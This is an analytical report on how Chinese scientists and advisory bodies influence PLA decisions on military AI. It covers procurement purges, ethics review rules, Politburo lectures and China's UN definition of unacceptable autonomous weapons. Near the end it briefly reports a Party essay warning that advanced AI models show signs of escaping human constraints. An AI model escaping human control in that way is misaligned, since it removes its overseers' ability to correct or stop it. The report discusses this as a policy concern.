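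Suppose an expert group writes a guideline for the imaginary drone that mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft in the rain, asking for software that makes no more than five such mistakes in 100. One member knows a laboratory that already manages this with a particular infrared sensor, and he writes the sensor into the guideline, so no other laboratory can compete. A reader of the guideline could not tell whether he did this because the sensor is the best available, because his former student runs the laboratory, or because the laboratory paid him.

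In 2018 the CMC Science and Technology Commission gave commercial technology a faster route into the military by setting up a rapid response team in Shenzhen, the southern city where many of China's electronics and drone companies are based, to find products the military could use. The Pentagon had opened a similar office in Silicon Valley in 2015, and the Chinese team looks like an imitation. It is unknown how many of the products the team found have reached the troops.

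In September 2018, the Science and Technology Commission joined government bodies in publishing guidance against academic misconduct, according to Caixin's *Former Head of Military Disease Control Body Stripped of Doctorate* (2019).

### Is it China's DARPA?

Foreign and Chinese writers have compared both the CMC Science and Technology Commission and the steering committee with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The Pentagon founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and the agency paid for early work on the internet and stealth aircraft.

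The CMC Science and Technology Commission resembles DARPA most closely in what it funds. Both support risky technology years before an army or navy would order it, and both rely heavily on outside laboratories. But the commission is also supposed to advise the CMC on defence science as a whole, a role DARPA does not have. In Washington, that work belonged for decades to groups such as the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts. The commission's director can recommend a technology to the leadership and then fund its development, which gives him more influence over policy than a DARPA director has, but also more reason to defend his earlier advice.

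The two differ more in independence. DARPA employs about 100 programme managers, usually for three to five years, and many come from universities or companies and later return. Congress votes on the agency's budget every year and can question its director in public. The 2016 reform gave China's military scientists some distance from the weapons buyers but not from the Party. Caixin's Chinese edition notes that Liu sat on the Central Committee elected in 2017 and Zhao on the one elected in 2022. Both were also serving generals or admirals under the command of the people they advised.

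DARPA keeps some programmes secret, but it publishes a budget of roughly $4 billion, names its managers and posts most of its calls for proposals. The CMC Science and Technology Commission publishes no comparable budget, and many of its calls circulate only among people with clearance. The nickname "China's DARPA" fits the commission's research grants fairly well, but it poorly describes how the commission makes decisions and whom it answers to.

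### Liu Guozhi on overtaking at the bend

On 22 October 2017, during the congress that put Liu on the Central Committee, state television's news service reported his view that military AI was a strategic opportunity for the PLA to "overtake on the bend". The phrase comes from motor racing, where a driver too slow to pass on the straight may get ahead by taking the inside line at a corner. The United States had a lead of decades in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft, but military AI was new to everyone, so a country that started behind might take the lead.

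Stokes gives a reason to doubt this. In earlier stages of its modernisation, China could imitate or steal technology from the United States and Russia. Intelligentization requires new technology and ways of fighting that no one has yet worked out, and developing these is much harder than copying. He also lists obstacles inside the PLA: too few skilled people, departments that do not share their work, and corruption.

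Liu's remarks are weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind. Xi had called for faster intelligentization in his speech to the same congress four days earlier, so Liu was publicly agreeing with him. Liu's organisation may have helped to put the idea into Xi's speech, as its mandate would allow, but no dated memo or draft showing this is publicly known. The influence of the weapons designers' 1986 report is much better documented.

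If Liu also had to warn Xi about the dangers of military AI, he was in an awkward position. The US Atomic Energy Commission once had a similar problem. From 1954 it was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics complained that promoting the industry weakened the commission's oversight of safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

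There is also a case for having the people who fund a technology assess it, since they usually know best how it fails and have an interest in finding out. In 2017, for example, DARPA began a programme to make machine-learning systems explain their outputs, because soldiers would not trust a system they could not understand. A Chinese expert group could do the same kind of work, probably better than a committee of lawyers.

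But researchers doing this kind of work start from the assumption that China wants the weapon. They can lower a drone's error rate, while someone else has to decide whether China should build such drones at all. A director who has publicly presented AI as the PLA's chance to overtake its rivals would find it hard to advise against building them. Liu may have warned Xi frankly in private, but the institution he led gave him little reason to, and no public record shows that a separate body was responsible for giving such warnings.

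### The missing academicians

Zhao's field was close to military AI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him in 2011 for his work on command and control systems, the networks and software through which commanders follow a battle and send orders. He was a 63-year-old vice admiral when the academy took down his profile in August 2026. Liu had belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Caixin found his name missing too but did not say when it was removed.

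In *PLA Watch #18*, written in April before the news about Zhao, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) counted at least nine academicians who had lost their titles in recent years. The known cases from 2026 cover most of the main branches of weapons science.

| Scientist | Field | What became public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Qi | Nuclear engineering | Lost his seat in the national legislature in February |
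| Liu Cangli | Nuclear weapons research | Lost his seat in the national legislature in February |
| Wu Manqing | Radar and electronic information systems | Missing from the engineering academy's list in March |
| Zhao Xiangeng | Nuclear engineering | Missing from the engineering academy's list in March |
| Wei Yiyin | Missile guidance and aerospace | Missing from the engineering academy's list in March |
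| Yang Wei | Fighter aircraft, including the J-20 | Missing from the sciences academy's list in March |
| Zhao Xiaozhe | Command and control systems | Missing from the engineering academy's list in August; expelled from the Party |
| Liu Guozhi | High-power microwaves | Missing from the sciences academy's list by August |

According to Caixin's *China Ousts Three Senior Defense Industry Figures From Legislature* (2026), the legislature announced that Luo, Liu Cangli and Zhou Xinmin, a former chairman of the state aircraft manufacturer, had lost their seats. The academies publicized their removals less. Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) reported that the names of Wu, Zhao Xiangeng and Wei were gone after a website update. A day later, Caixin's *Chief Designer of China’s J-20 Stealth Fighter Disappears From Elite Academic Roster* (2026)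 reported that Yang's name was gone too. By then he had reportedly not appeared in public for more than a year.

Investigations had extended to scientists well before 2026. In March 2023, Wang Xiaojun, a rocket engine specialist who ran the state academy that builds China's launch vehicles, joined the country's top political advisory body, which later expelled him. The South China Morning Post noted that his recent papers were about reusable rockets and fuel efficiency.

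A deleted academy profile could follow from faked data, a bribe, a leaked secret or a resignation under pressure. Under the academies' 2014 statutes, as China News Service summarised them, the Chinese Academy of Sciences revokes a title for especially serious breaches of scientific ethics, for harming the national interest, or for breaking the law. The engineering academy's grounds are similar. A member of the sciences academy may also give up the title voluntarily.

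Chinese institutions sometimes disclose more. In 2019 the Army Medical University published a notice explaining why it had withdrawn the doctorate of the former head of a military disease control body. The university said he had copied from a dissertation written seven years earlier, which had a similar title, methods and results. No such notice has appeared for Liu or Zhao, whose cases matter far more to the PLA.

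Zhao's case received one official mention, on 29 October 2026, when the Central Committee confirmed his expulsion from the Party. Xinhua's communiqué listed him among 16 people whose cases the CMC had reported, all for "serious violations of discipline and law", and gave no details of what he had done. The Party's civilian discipline inspectors reported another 18 cases, including that of Jin Donghan, a marine engine specialist and former president of Tianjin University.

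Liu's absence from the list does not mean that the Party has cleared him. The plenum had to confirm the expulsion of current Central Committee members, and Liu had left the committee in 2022.

### The purge of the weapons buyers and the high command

The scientists disappeared while Xi was removing the commanders they had served. On 24 January 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the CMC's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. *Breaking News Bombshell! Official Confirmation* (Erickson 2026) reproduces the notice, which contained only the usual phrase about suspected violations of discipline and law.

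Both men lost their seats on the state CMC on 28 August, ten days after Caixin's report on Liu Guozhi and Zhao. Ten other people left the legislature at the same time, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). They included Ju Qiansheng, a former commander of the Strategic Support Force, and Zhong Shaojun, a former director of the CMC General Office, which handles the papers that go to Xi. The purge had thus reached both the service that probably led the PLA's work on AI and the office that would handle advice about it.

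The Politburo approved the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the Party on 21 September. Xinhua's English notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), was three paragraphs long and did not describe the charges. Xinhua's Chinese report said the two had formed cliques, been disloyal and dishonest to the Party, taken huge sums for helping people win promotion, accepted gifts, and failed to control their relatives and staff. The Chinese report did not mention weapons or equipment.

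That omission is curious, since Zhang Youxia had run the Equipment Development Department until 2017. His successor there, Li Shangfu, was removed as defence minister in 2023 after seven months in the post. In May 2026 a military court gave Li and another former minister, Wei Fenghe, death sentences that become life imprisonment after two years. It found Li guilty of taking and offering bribes but published no amounts, according to JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* (2026). The department's next head, Xu Xueqiang, lost his seat in the legislature in June, according to Today.Az's *China removes 6 PLA officers, ex-financial regulator from national legislature* (2026). The first three heads of the department that buys the PLA's weapons and the first two directors of the body that advises on those weapons have all fallen from power.

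### Cleaning up procurement

One explanation is that these people were stealing or helping others steal. Weapons projects are secret and expensive, and few people can judge whether a radar is worth its price, so a dishonest reviewer is unlikely to be caught.

There is good evidence of corruption among the buyers. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department asked the public for tips about corruption in military purchasing, which it said was in the hands of a small circle of people. A year later state television announced that Li Shangfu had "seriously contaminated the political ecology of the army's equipment field", according to The Edge Singapore.

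In March 2026 a court gave Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a suspended death sentence for bribery, embezzlement and insider trading involving more than $89 million. Morris and colleagues report that, according to official statements, he used defence-sector contracts and appointments for private gain. Yang Wei, the fighter designer, was a vice president of the same company, and Zhou Xinmin was its chairman after Tan. Because all three held senior posts at one firm, it looks as if investigators followed money or contacts from one suspect to the next. In Yang's case this is a guess, because no charge against him is public.

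The same gap exists in the other scientists' cases. Zhao Xiaozhe may have sold places in a research programme or paid for a promotion, or the Party may have objected to his friends. The published phrase fits all three explanations. The charges against Zhang Youxia show that a former weapons buyer can be purged largely over loyalty. RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia’s Purge Could Mean for China’s 21st Party Congress* (2026) had already found hints of faction-building in the language of the January announcement.

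### The price of bad news

A second explanation concerns the purge's effects more than its motives. RSIS expected it to breed mistrust and anxiety throughout the Party and the state. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*, Xi had trusted Zhang Youxia enough to exempt him from the retirement age in 2022. An expert who lacks that history with Xi has little reason to feel safer. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reported that some analysts believe the campaign now targets officials who perform badly as well as corrupt ones. If so, an engineer who admits that his project is late may risk an investigation.

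No public case shows that the Party punished a scientist for an unwelcome technical opinion. The idea that advisers have become afraid to speak is an inference from how sensible people in their position would act, and they have incentives both to speak and to stay silent.

Suppose a reviewer has to sign the test report on the imaginary drone. In the past he might have passed it because the chief designer was an old friend or because the company paid him. If inspectors now look into such ties, he has good reason to report the 19 mistakes in 100, and his advice gets better. But suppose that a powerful general has promised Xi the drone by 2027. The reviewer who fails it is then responsible for the delay. He may also worry that, if the official who appointed him is arrested, investigators will treat the bad report as a favour to a rival company. He could protect himself by asking for another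 year of tests, or by burying the error rate in an appendix. (A frightened officer may falsify figures as well, which would spoil any AI system that learns from them.)

The number of advisers investigated or purged does little to distinguish between the two explanations. Today.Az relayed reports that the holders of roughly 52 percent of senior PLA positions have been investigated or purged in recent years. If each director of the CMC Science and Technology Commission had faced that risk independently, the chance of losing both would have been about 27 percent (0.52 × 0.52). This estimate is crude because the cases are surely connected, but it shows that losing two directors in a row need not mean that Xi had turned against scientists in particular.

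Morris and colleagues think the damage depends on how far the anti-corruption campaign goes. A narrow campaign might improve coordination without delaying weapons projects, but a broad or long one could break up teams whose knowledge took decades to build. They draw on the economist Barry Naughton, who argues that a state cannot simultaneously give companies autonomy, supervise them strictly and make them serve its policy goals. Mingda Qiu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Wu that the anti-corruption drive was no longer a campaign and was "here to stay".

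Corruption is the better-supported explanation for the fall of Li Shangfu and Tan Ruisong, and perhaps of some of the scientists around them. It doesn't rule out the other explanation, because removing a dishonest reviewer can still frighten an honest one, especially when the authorities won't say what the dishonest one did. Other experts can't tell from Zhao's deleted profile what to avoid. If a published judgment against him described a rigged call for proposals, they would know, and they could report a failing drone with less fear of sharing his fate.

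## Civilian AI scientists as advisers

Wu Manqing, the radar specialist whose name disappeared from the engineering academy's website in March 2026, also advised the government on civilian AI. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology put him on a 27-member committee with computer scientists from leading universities and people from technology companies.

Civilian AI scientists know better than most officials what AI can and can't do. They might influence the PLA's decisions by advising ministries, reviewing research for ethical problems, or lecturing the Politburo. Each route leaves some public record, but the record seldom shows whether the scientists influenced a particular weapon.

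### The strategic advisory committee

The ministry announced the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee at the launch meeting for the New Generation AI Development Plan, China's 2017 national AI strategy. The committee advises on "major deployments" in China's AI development, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, heads it. The other members are 16 academicians, five researchers and professors, and five industry representatives. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, told a Chinese newspaper that the committee gives the government strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry.

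According to Elsa Kania's 2017 analysis, summarised in Jamestown Foundation's *China's AI Ambitions* (2025), the plan called on universities, companies and the military industry to coordinate and share resources. A Party commission for "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology and other resources between the military and civilian sectors, had an official role in the plan. Tsinghua University, where the committee member Xue Lan teaches, openly supported the policy. Its vice president, You Zheng, described the university's commitment in *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

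A member such as Wu could therefore bring knowledge of military needs to a discussion about civilian AI. There is less evidence that civilian advice reaches discussions about military AI. The committee's published task does not mention weapons, and when CSET profiled the members, Chinese media had reported only two events that all of them attended. These were the launch in 2017 and a February 2019 conference of the office that promotes the AI plan, which brings together 15 ministries and commissions. Ministers may also consult members one at a time, but outsiders would see no evidence of it.

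### Eight principles for AI

In June 2019 a separate expert group under the same ministry issued eight principles for governing AI. Its members were researchers at Chinese universities, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019). Other experts, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, reportedly sent written comments while the group was working.

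The principles stress international cooperation. One of them, "agile governance", calls for dealing with problems as they arise, which is hard to do through legislation because Chinese laws can take a long time to pass. Daly and colleagues found that the principles lacked legal force, like similar guidelines elsewhere. In February 2019 the US Department of Defense had promised to develop ethical principles for defence uses of AI. The Chinese group worked for a civilian ministry that has no authority over the PLA, so even a principle aimed at weapons would not have bound the armed forces.

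Zeng Yi, one of China's most outspoken scientists on AI risk, has belonged to the national governance committee since 2019. He has also chaired the ethics panel for information technology and AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences since 2021, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. When one person sits on several bodies, foreigners can easily mistake his opinion for a consensus among those bodies.

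### Does ethics review cover weapons?

Ethics review could give civilian experts more power than a list of principles does, because a reviewer can stop a project. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued instructions for the review system, translated in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). They told the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission to guide the system and list high-risk research. A year later the Party reduced that commission to an expert committee. Under the detailed rules that followed, the Ministry of Science and Technology "should listen to" the committee's advice on important matters, which leaves the decisions with the ministry.

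The 2022 instructions forbid research that harms human life and make no exception for the armed forces. Read literally, they would outlaw work on missiles. China continues that work, so the drafters probably had other research in mind. In its report on the later rules, the South China Morning Post mentioned the case of He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies and was sentenced to three years in prison in 2019.

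In September 2023, ten bodies, including the military's CMC Science and Technology Commission, issued China's first regulations on how institutions should conduct ethics reviews. But the text, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), does not mention military research, even to exempt it.

The rules apply to universities, research institutions, hospitals and companies, among others. If a university laboratory were writing the target-recognition software for the drone that confuses fishing boats with patrol craft, the university would need an ethics committee of at least seven people, including specialists in ethics and law and some members from other institutions. The project leader submits the research plan, an account of the risks and the source of funding. At least five members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must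 approve the project. The committee normally reviews the project again within a year and can suspend or end it. In an emergency the committee may have to decide within 72 hours, but the university can't skip the review.

Some research then needs a second review by at least five other experts. The rules list seven kinds, including work on human embryos and software that can sway public opinion. The seventh is the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health, a description that fits a drone that picks its own targets well.

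However, provincial departments or State Council ministries organise the second review, and the PLA answers to neither. The university would also have to register its research plan on a national platform built by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which seems unlikely for research on a secret weapon. One article deals with national security and state secrets, but it only requires people to handle such matters "properly and in accordance with laws and regulations". Another lets supervising departments keep special rules for their own fields, but the text defines these departments as State Council ministries, which excludes the CMC.

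The Chinese notice that accompanied the rules leaves the same gap. According to the notice, the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission approved the rules. The issuing bodies addressed the notice to local departments, State Council departments and unnamed "relevant units", which may or may not include military ones.

Whether the rules cover a weapon therefore seems to depend on who does the research. The rules as written cover a university or defence company working for the PLA, since they make no exception for military customers. A laboratory inside the PLA might count as a research institution, but the rules name no authority to supervise its reviews. The CMC Science and Technology Commission may have signed the rules with something other than weapons in mind, such as medical trials at military hospitals. It isn't clear whether the PLA has its own ethics rules for weapons research,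 or what they would require.

In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies added rules specifically for AI, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Reviewers must now check whether users can control a system and intervene in its basic operation, and whether responsibility can be traced through its logs. The imaginary drone would fail the control check once jamming cut its radio link. But the new rules don't mention military research either. They again give supervision to State Council and provincial departments, and they give no one explicit power to apply the control check to the PLA.

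Reviewers may also hesitate to use their powers. A university's ethics committee depends on the university for its staff and budget, and a university that wants more military contracts has a reason to appoint agreeable members. The rules require members to judge independently and to step aside when they have a conflict of interest, but they do not protect a member who votes against a project that the PLA wants.

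### Defence engineers on a civilian committee

In November 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology created a 65-member committee to set technical standards for humanoid robots. Such standards can determine, for example, how a robot encrypts its communications and whether a state buyer may purchase it. The committee's vice chairs include Wang Xingxing and Peng Zhihui, the founders of the robot makers Unitree and Agibot.

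*New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) describes the members who sit with them. Fan Chang comes from an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company whose products support the PLA's electronic warfare and command systems. Three members come from the Seven Sons of National Defense universities. A fourth works at a university that has helped an aircraft design institute develop military drones.

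Cheung expects military requirements to influence the standards, and he expects the robots to be "dual-use by design". The five members just mentioned make up less than 8 percent of the committee, although Huawei, SenseTime and other companies under US restrictions also hold seats. His evidence is mostly the membership list, and he cites no standard that requires a specifically military feature. A requirement for secure communications would not be specifically military, because factory robots need them too. His argument is weaker when he includes a researcher from a government disaster institute on the ground that robots able to clear rubble could help troops fighting in a city.

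The list shows that the label "civilian" says little about a Chinese robotics expert. A professor from Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, can help write the rules for warehouse robots while his colleagues work on missiles. But any influence the committee passes between the two sectors probably runs from the defence industry to civilian products. Wang Xingxing may learn from other members what the PLA would like to buy, but his seat gives him no say in whether the PLA mounts guns on robots.

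### Lectures to the Politburo

Two members of the strategic advisory committee, Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, have given lectures to China's top leaders at Politburo study sessions. These sessions take place roughly every six weeks and cover one subject each, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). An expert lectures, Politburo members discuss the subject, and Xi gives a speech.

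| Date | Speaker | Institution | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Gao Wen | Peking University | The state of AI and its trends |
| 24 July 2023 | Zhao Dongbin | Academy of Military Sciences | Military governance |
| 25 April 2025 | Zheng Nanning | Xi'an Jiaotong University | Developing and supervising AI |
| 30 July 2026 | Sun Zheng | CMC strategic planning office | Modernising defence and the armed forces |

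After Gao's lecture, Xi compared AI to the lead goose of a flock because it can stimulate other fields. He wanted China to be at the forefront of AI theory and to control the core technologies, according to the official report translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018). After Zheng's lecture in 2025, he pressed for Chinese-made chips and basic software, and for systems to give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Both reports include his call for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and neither mentions the PLA.

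When the Politburo did take up military AI, in July 2026, the lecturer came from the CMC's own staff. After Sun's talk, Xi called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for gradually building an intelligent military system, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He named combat capability as the ultimate test of modernisation. He also wanted closer supervision of major projects, which is understandable after the purge of the weapons buyers. Xinhua's longer Chinese report contains no call for military AI to be safe or controllable, but official summaries leave out a good deal, so someone may still have raised the matter.

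Zhao Dongbin, who gave the 2023 lecture on military affairs, also came from inside the PLA. At that session, Xi called for professional assessment throughout military management. In the English text of CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasized Comprehensively Strengthening Military Governance* (2023), he tells officials to "depart from the path" of such assessment, but the Chinese phrase beside it means to open up that path. Professional assessment could give technical experts more influence over weapons projects. The report has no details on who would do the assessing or whether a bad result would stop a project.

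In these four sessions, university scientists explained AI mainly in terms of science and the economy, and military staff explained the armed forces. Four sessions are too few to establish a general pattern, and Sun may have consulted civilian scientists before he spoke.

The official reports always name the speaker and the topic, and they devote most of their length to Xi's speech. They also note, in nearly the same words each time, that the speaker made suggestions and that the members listened carefully and held a discussion. They don't reveal the suggestions or what was said in the discussion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Xi adopted a lecturer's advice, ignored it, or had already reached his conclusions.

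There are reasons to suspect that Xi had often settled on policies before the study sessions about them. Gao spoke more than a year after the government published its AI plan, so the leadership had already made AI a priority. DigiChina quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote in 2007 that study sessions also send signals to lower officials, help leaders agree among themselves and improve their public image. Outside specialists often read the sessions as signals. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, the researcher Kristy Loke took the 2025 session as confirmation that Xi still wanted strong state support for technology while leaving breakthroughs largely to the market. She thought the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had not changed his strategy.

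One lecture to Chinese officials did become public. In 2018, Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to the standing committee of China's legislature. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018) translates his text. He described an "angel camp" that expected great benefits from AI and a "devil camp" that considered it more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible cause of a third world war. He also warned that unrealistic goals had led to several slumps in AI research. Readers can compare these points with the laws the legislature later passed. But the legislature does not command the PLA, and there is no similar text of Sun's lecture to compare with the CMC's decisions.

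### Research on chokepoints

Some of China's highest-level decision makers also read the results of a scholarly study of "chokepoints", technologies such as advanced chips that China needs and foreign governments can withhold, according to Jamestown Foundation's summary of a 2023 article by Michael Laha. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state research funder, awarded the grant for the study in 2019. Six lead scholars managed dozens of researchers with expertise in innovation studies.

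The researchers found gaps in research funding and in the recruitment of skilled people for China's chip industry. They called for universities and companies to work together on selected problems and borrowed American and Japanese methods for identifying chokepoints. One of their papers foreshadowed the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023.

That sequence is better evidence of influence than a Politburo lecture, because the research preceded a decision in the same direction. It is still weaker than the evidence from 1986, when Deng Xiaoping answered the scientists' letter within two days. The Party had other reasons to put science under tighter central direction. It had pursued self-reliance in chips since 1986, and American export controls had made that goal more urgent. The scholars may have supplied a design for the new commission or described an idea officials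 were already discussing.

Chips are used in weapons as well as phones, so the research could have helped the PLA indirectly. However, the scholars were working on how China could obtain technology its leaders already wanted. Jamestown's summary includes no recommendation about what the PLA should or should not build with it.

### A warning in the Party's theory journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned of a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, that could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest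 language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

Chinese scientists have given similar warnings in public. On a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng Yi said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from bringing catastrophic risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* records that Xue Lan complained on the same panel that international agreements on AI were fragmented. Leading Chinese AI experts have also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of the most advanced AI.

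Chinese scientists may therefore have helped bring this fear into the Party's own writing. Tan had raised a version of it with the legislature eight years earlier. But foreign researchers have issued the same warnings, and the resemblance alone isn't enough to tell whose work the essay's writers had read. The writers may also have had a diplomatic purpose, since Xi had been pressing for international AI rules and a common danger is a good argument for such rules.

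The essay is much weaker evidence of influence on the PLA. Xi had already called for more unmanned and intelligent technology in the armed forces less than four months before the essay. If the essay leads to a change in a military budget or rule, outsiders are unlikely to see it within weeks.

The leadership could also accept the warning about AI that can outwit its makers and still build the weapons. The hypothetical drone needs only enough software to find a ship, and a leader who fears a much more capable AI may not be alarmed by something so simple. Scientists who wanted to limit such drones would need a different argument, and they would have to get it to the people who command the PLA.

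## China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon at the United Nations

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, and China wants to ban only weapons that have all five. Almost no weapon that exists, or that an army would want, has all of them.

China submitted the paper to talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action. States have disputed the exact definition since the talks began in 2014. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A Group of Governmental Experts has done the detailed work since 2017, though many of its delegates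 are diplomats.

### From a ban on use to two classes of weapon

In December 2016 China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of these weapons, modelled on the convention's protocol on blinding lasers. Its next position paper, in April 2018, no longer asked for one, as Elsa Kania noted in Lawfare. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Campaigners in the room reported that the delegation stressed the words "limited to use only". Such a ban would let states continue to develop and build the weapons.

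On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The two announcements are compatible, since holding a contest is different from using the weapons in war, and a government may want to understand a weapon that its rivals could build. In 1988, Liu Huaqiu made the same case for mastering the neutron bomb.

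If a ban covers only use, an army can still build the weapon, train with it and store it until a war gives it a strong reason to break the ban. The laser protocol that China took as its model has a similar gap. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but doesn't forbid them to develop such lasers.

China first set out its five features in 2018, as a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in general. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes a study that calls this definition "somewhat narrow". Under it, a weapon that lacked even one feature was not a lethal autonomous weapon, and so fell outside the subject of the talks.

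In December 2021 Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted the country's first position paper on military AI as a whole to a review conference of the convention, according to Zhao's *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (2021). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) raises concerns about strategic security, rules and ethics.

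The 2022 paper returned to autonomous weapons but used the five features to define only the "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, rather than the whole subject as before. China proposed that states regulate a second class of "acceptable" weapons. This was a concession because it brought weapons that lack one or more of the features back into the discussion, although it did not widen the proposed ban.

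### The five features

The first feature is lethality, which China defines as "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". A drone that only takes photographs lacks it. A drone that picks out a house as a target and sends the coordinates to a gun crew also lacks it, even though a mistake in choosing the target could kill the people inside.

China defines autonomy as the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task". Whether a weapon meets this definition depends on when the task begins. If it begins when someone chooses the area and launches the weapon, a person has intervened and no weapon is fully autonomous, but if it begins after the launch, many weapons could be. China did not specify when the task begins, but it encouraged states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy.

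A weapon is impossible to terminate if nobody can stop it once it has started, so a weapon with a working off switch falls outside the ban. The paper does not explain how to classify a weapon whose off switch works by radio and fails when an enemy jams the signal.

China describes indiscriminate killing as killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Software that looks for tanks and often picks tractors is dangerous, but it does not fit this description because it still chooses among targets. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, so requiring this feature limits the ban to weapons that are illegal anyway.

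Evolution means the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". The paper does not specify whose expectations count. An engineer who builds a drone to improve with practice presumably expects it to improve, and could argue that almost anything it learned was foreseeable. China asked for better criteria for evolution as well.

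### Three weapons put to the test

Three invented weapons show how the features work together. All three resemble systems that armies already use or are trying to build.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into the target. This one looks for radar vehicles, and its operator can call it back by pressing a button.

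The second weapon is a rapid-fire gun that protects a warship from missiles. In automatic mode it picks its targets and fires without a sailor's approval, though a sailor can switch it off. A missile flying at 850 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in about three and a half seconds, which leaves little time for approval.

The third is a swarm of 40 attack drones sent to destroy air defence vehicles. The drones share pictures of what they find and use them to retrain their recognition software in the field. They are out of radio contact for six hours, during which nobody can stop them.

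| Feature | Loitering munition with a recall button | Defensive gun in automatic mode | Swarm that retrains in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes, if it can hit a crewed aircraft | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No, while the operator supervises it | Arguable | Yes, if the task begins after launch |
| Impossible to terminate | No | No | Yes, for six hours |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
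| Evolution | No | No | Perhaps |
| Inside China's proposed ban | No | No | No |

The munition and the gun clearly fall outside the ban, and few governments would want to ban either of them outright. It is harder to justify excluding the swarm, which kills without supervision, cannot be recalled, and by the sixth hour is running different software from what its makers tested. It still falls outside the ban because it looks for a particular kind of target. If the retraining went wrong and the drones began to attack ambulances, that would be a disaster and probably a war crime by someone, but the owner could deny that the swarm kills regardless of target, because it would still be searching for vehicles of a certain shape.

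The ban would cover only a weapon that attacks whatever it meets, including its own side's soldiers, cannot be stopped, and acquires abilities its designers did not foresee. No sensible commander would want such a weapon, so China could sign a treaty against it without cancelling any useful project.

The definition also leaves a gap between its two classes. China describes acceptable weapons as "always under human control", able to be suspended at any time, and compliant with the laws of war. A lethal weapon may have or lack each of the other four features, which gives 16 combinations. The ban covers one of them. Two more fit the description of an acceptable weapon, which must be controllable, stoppable and able to tell targets apart, but may or may not evolve. The remaining 13 belong to neither class, though some of them are unlikely ever to exist in a real weapon.

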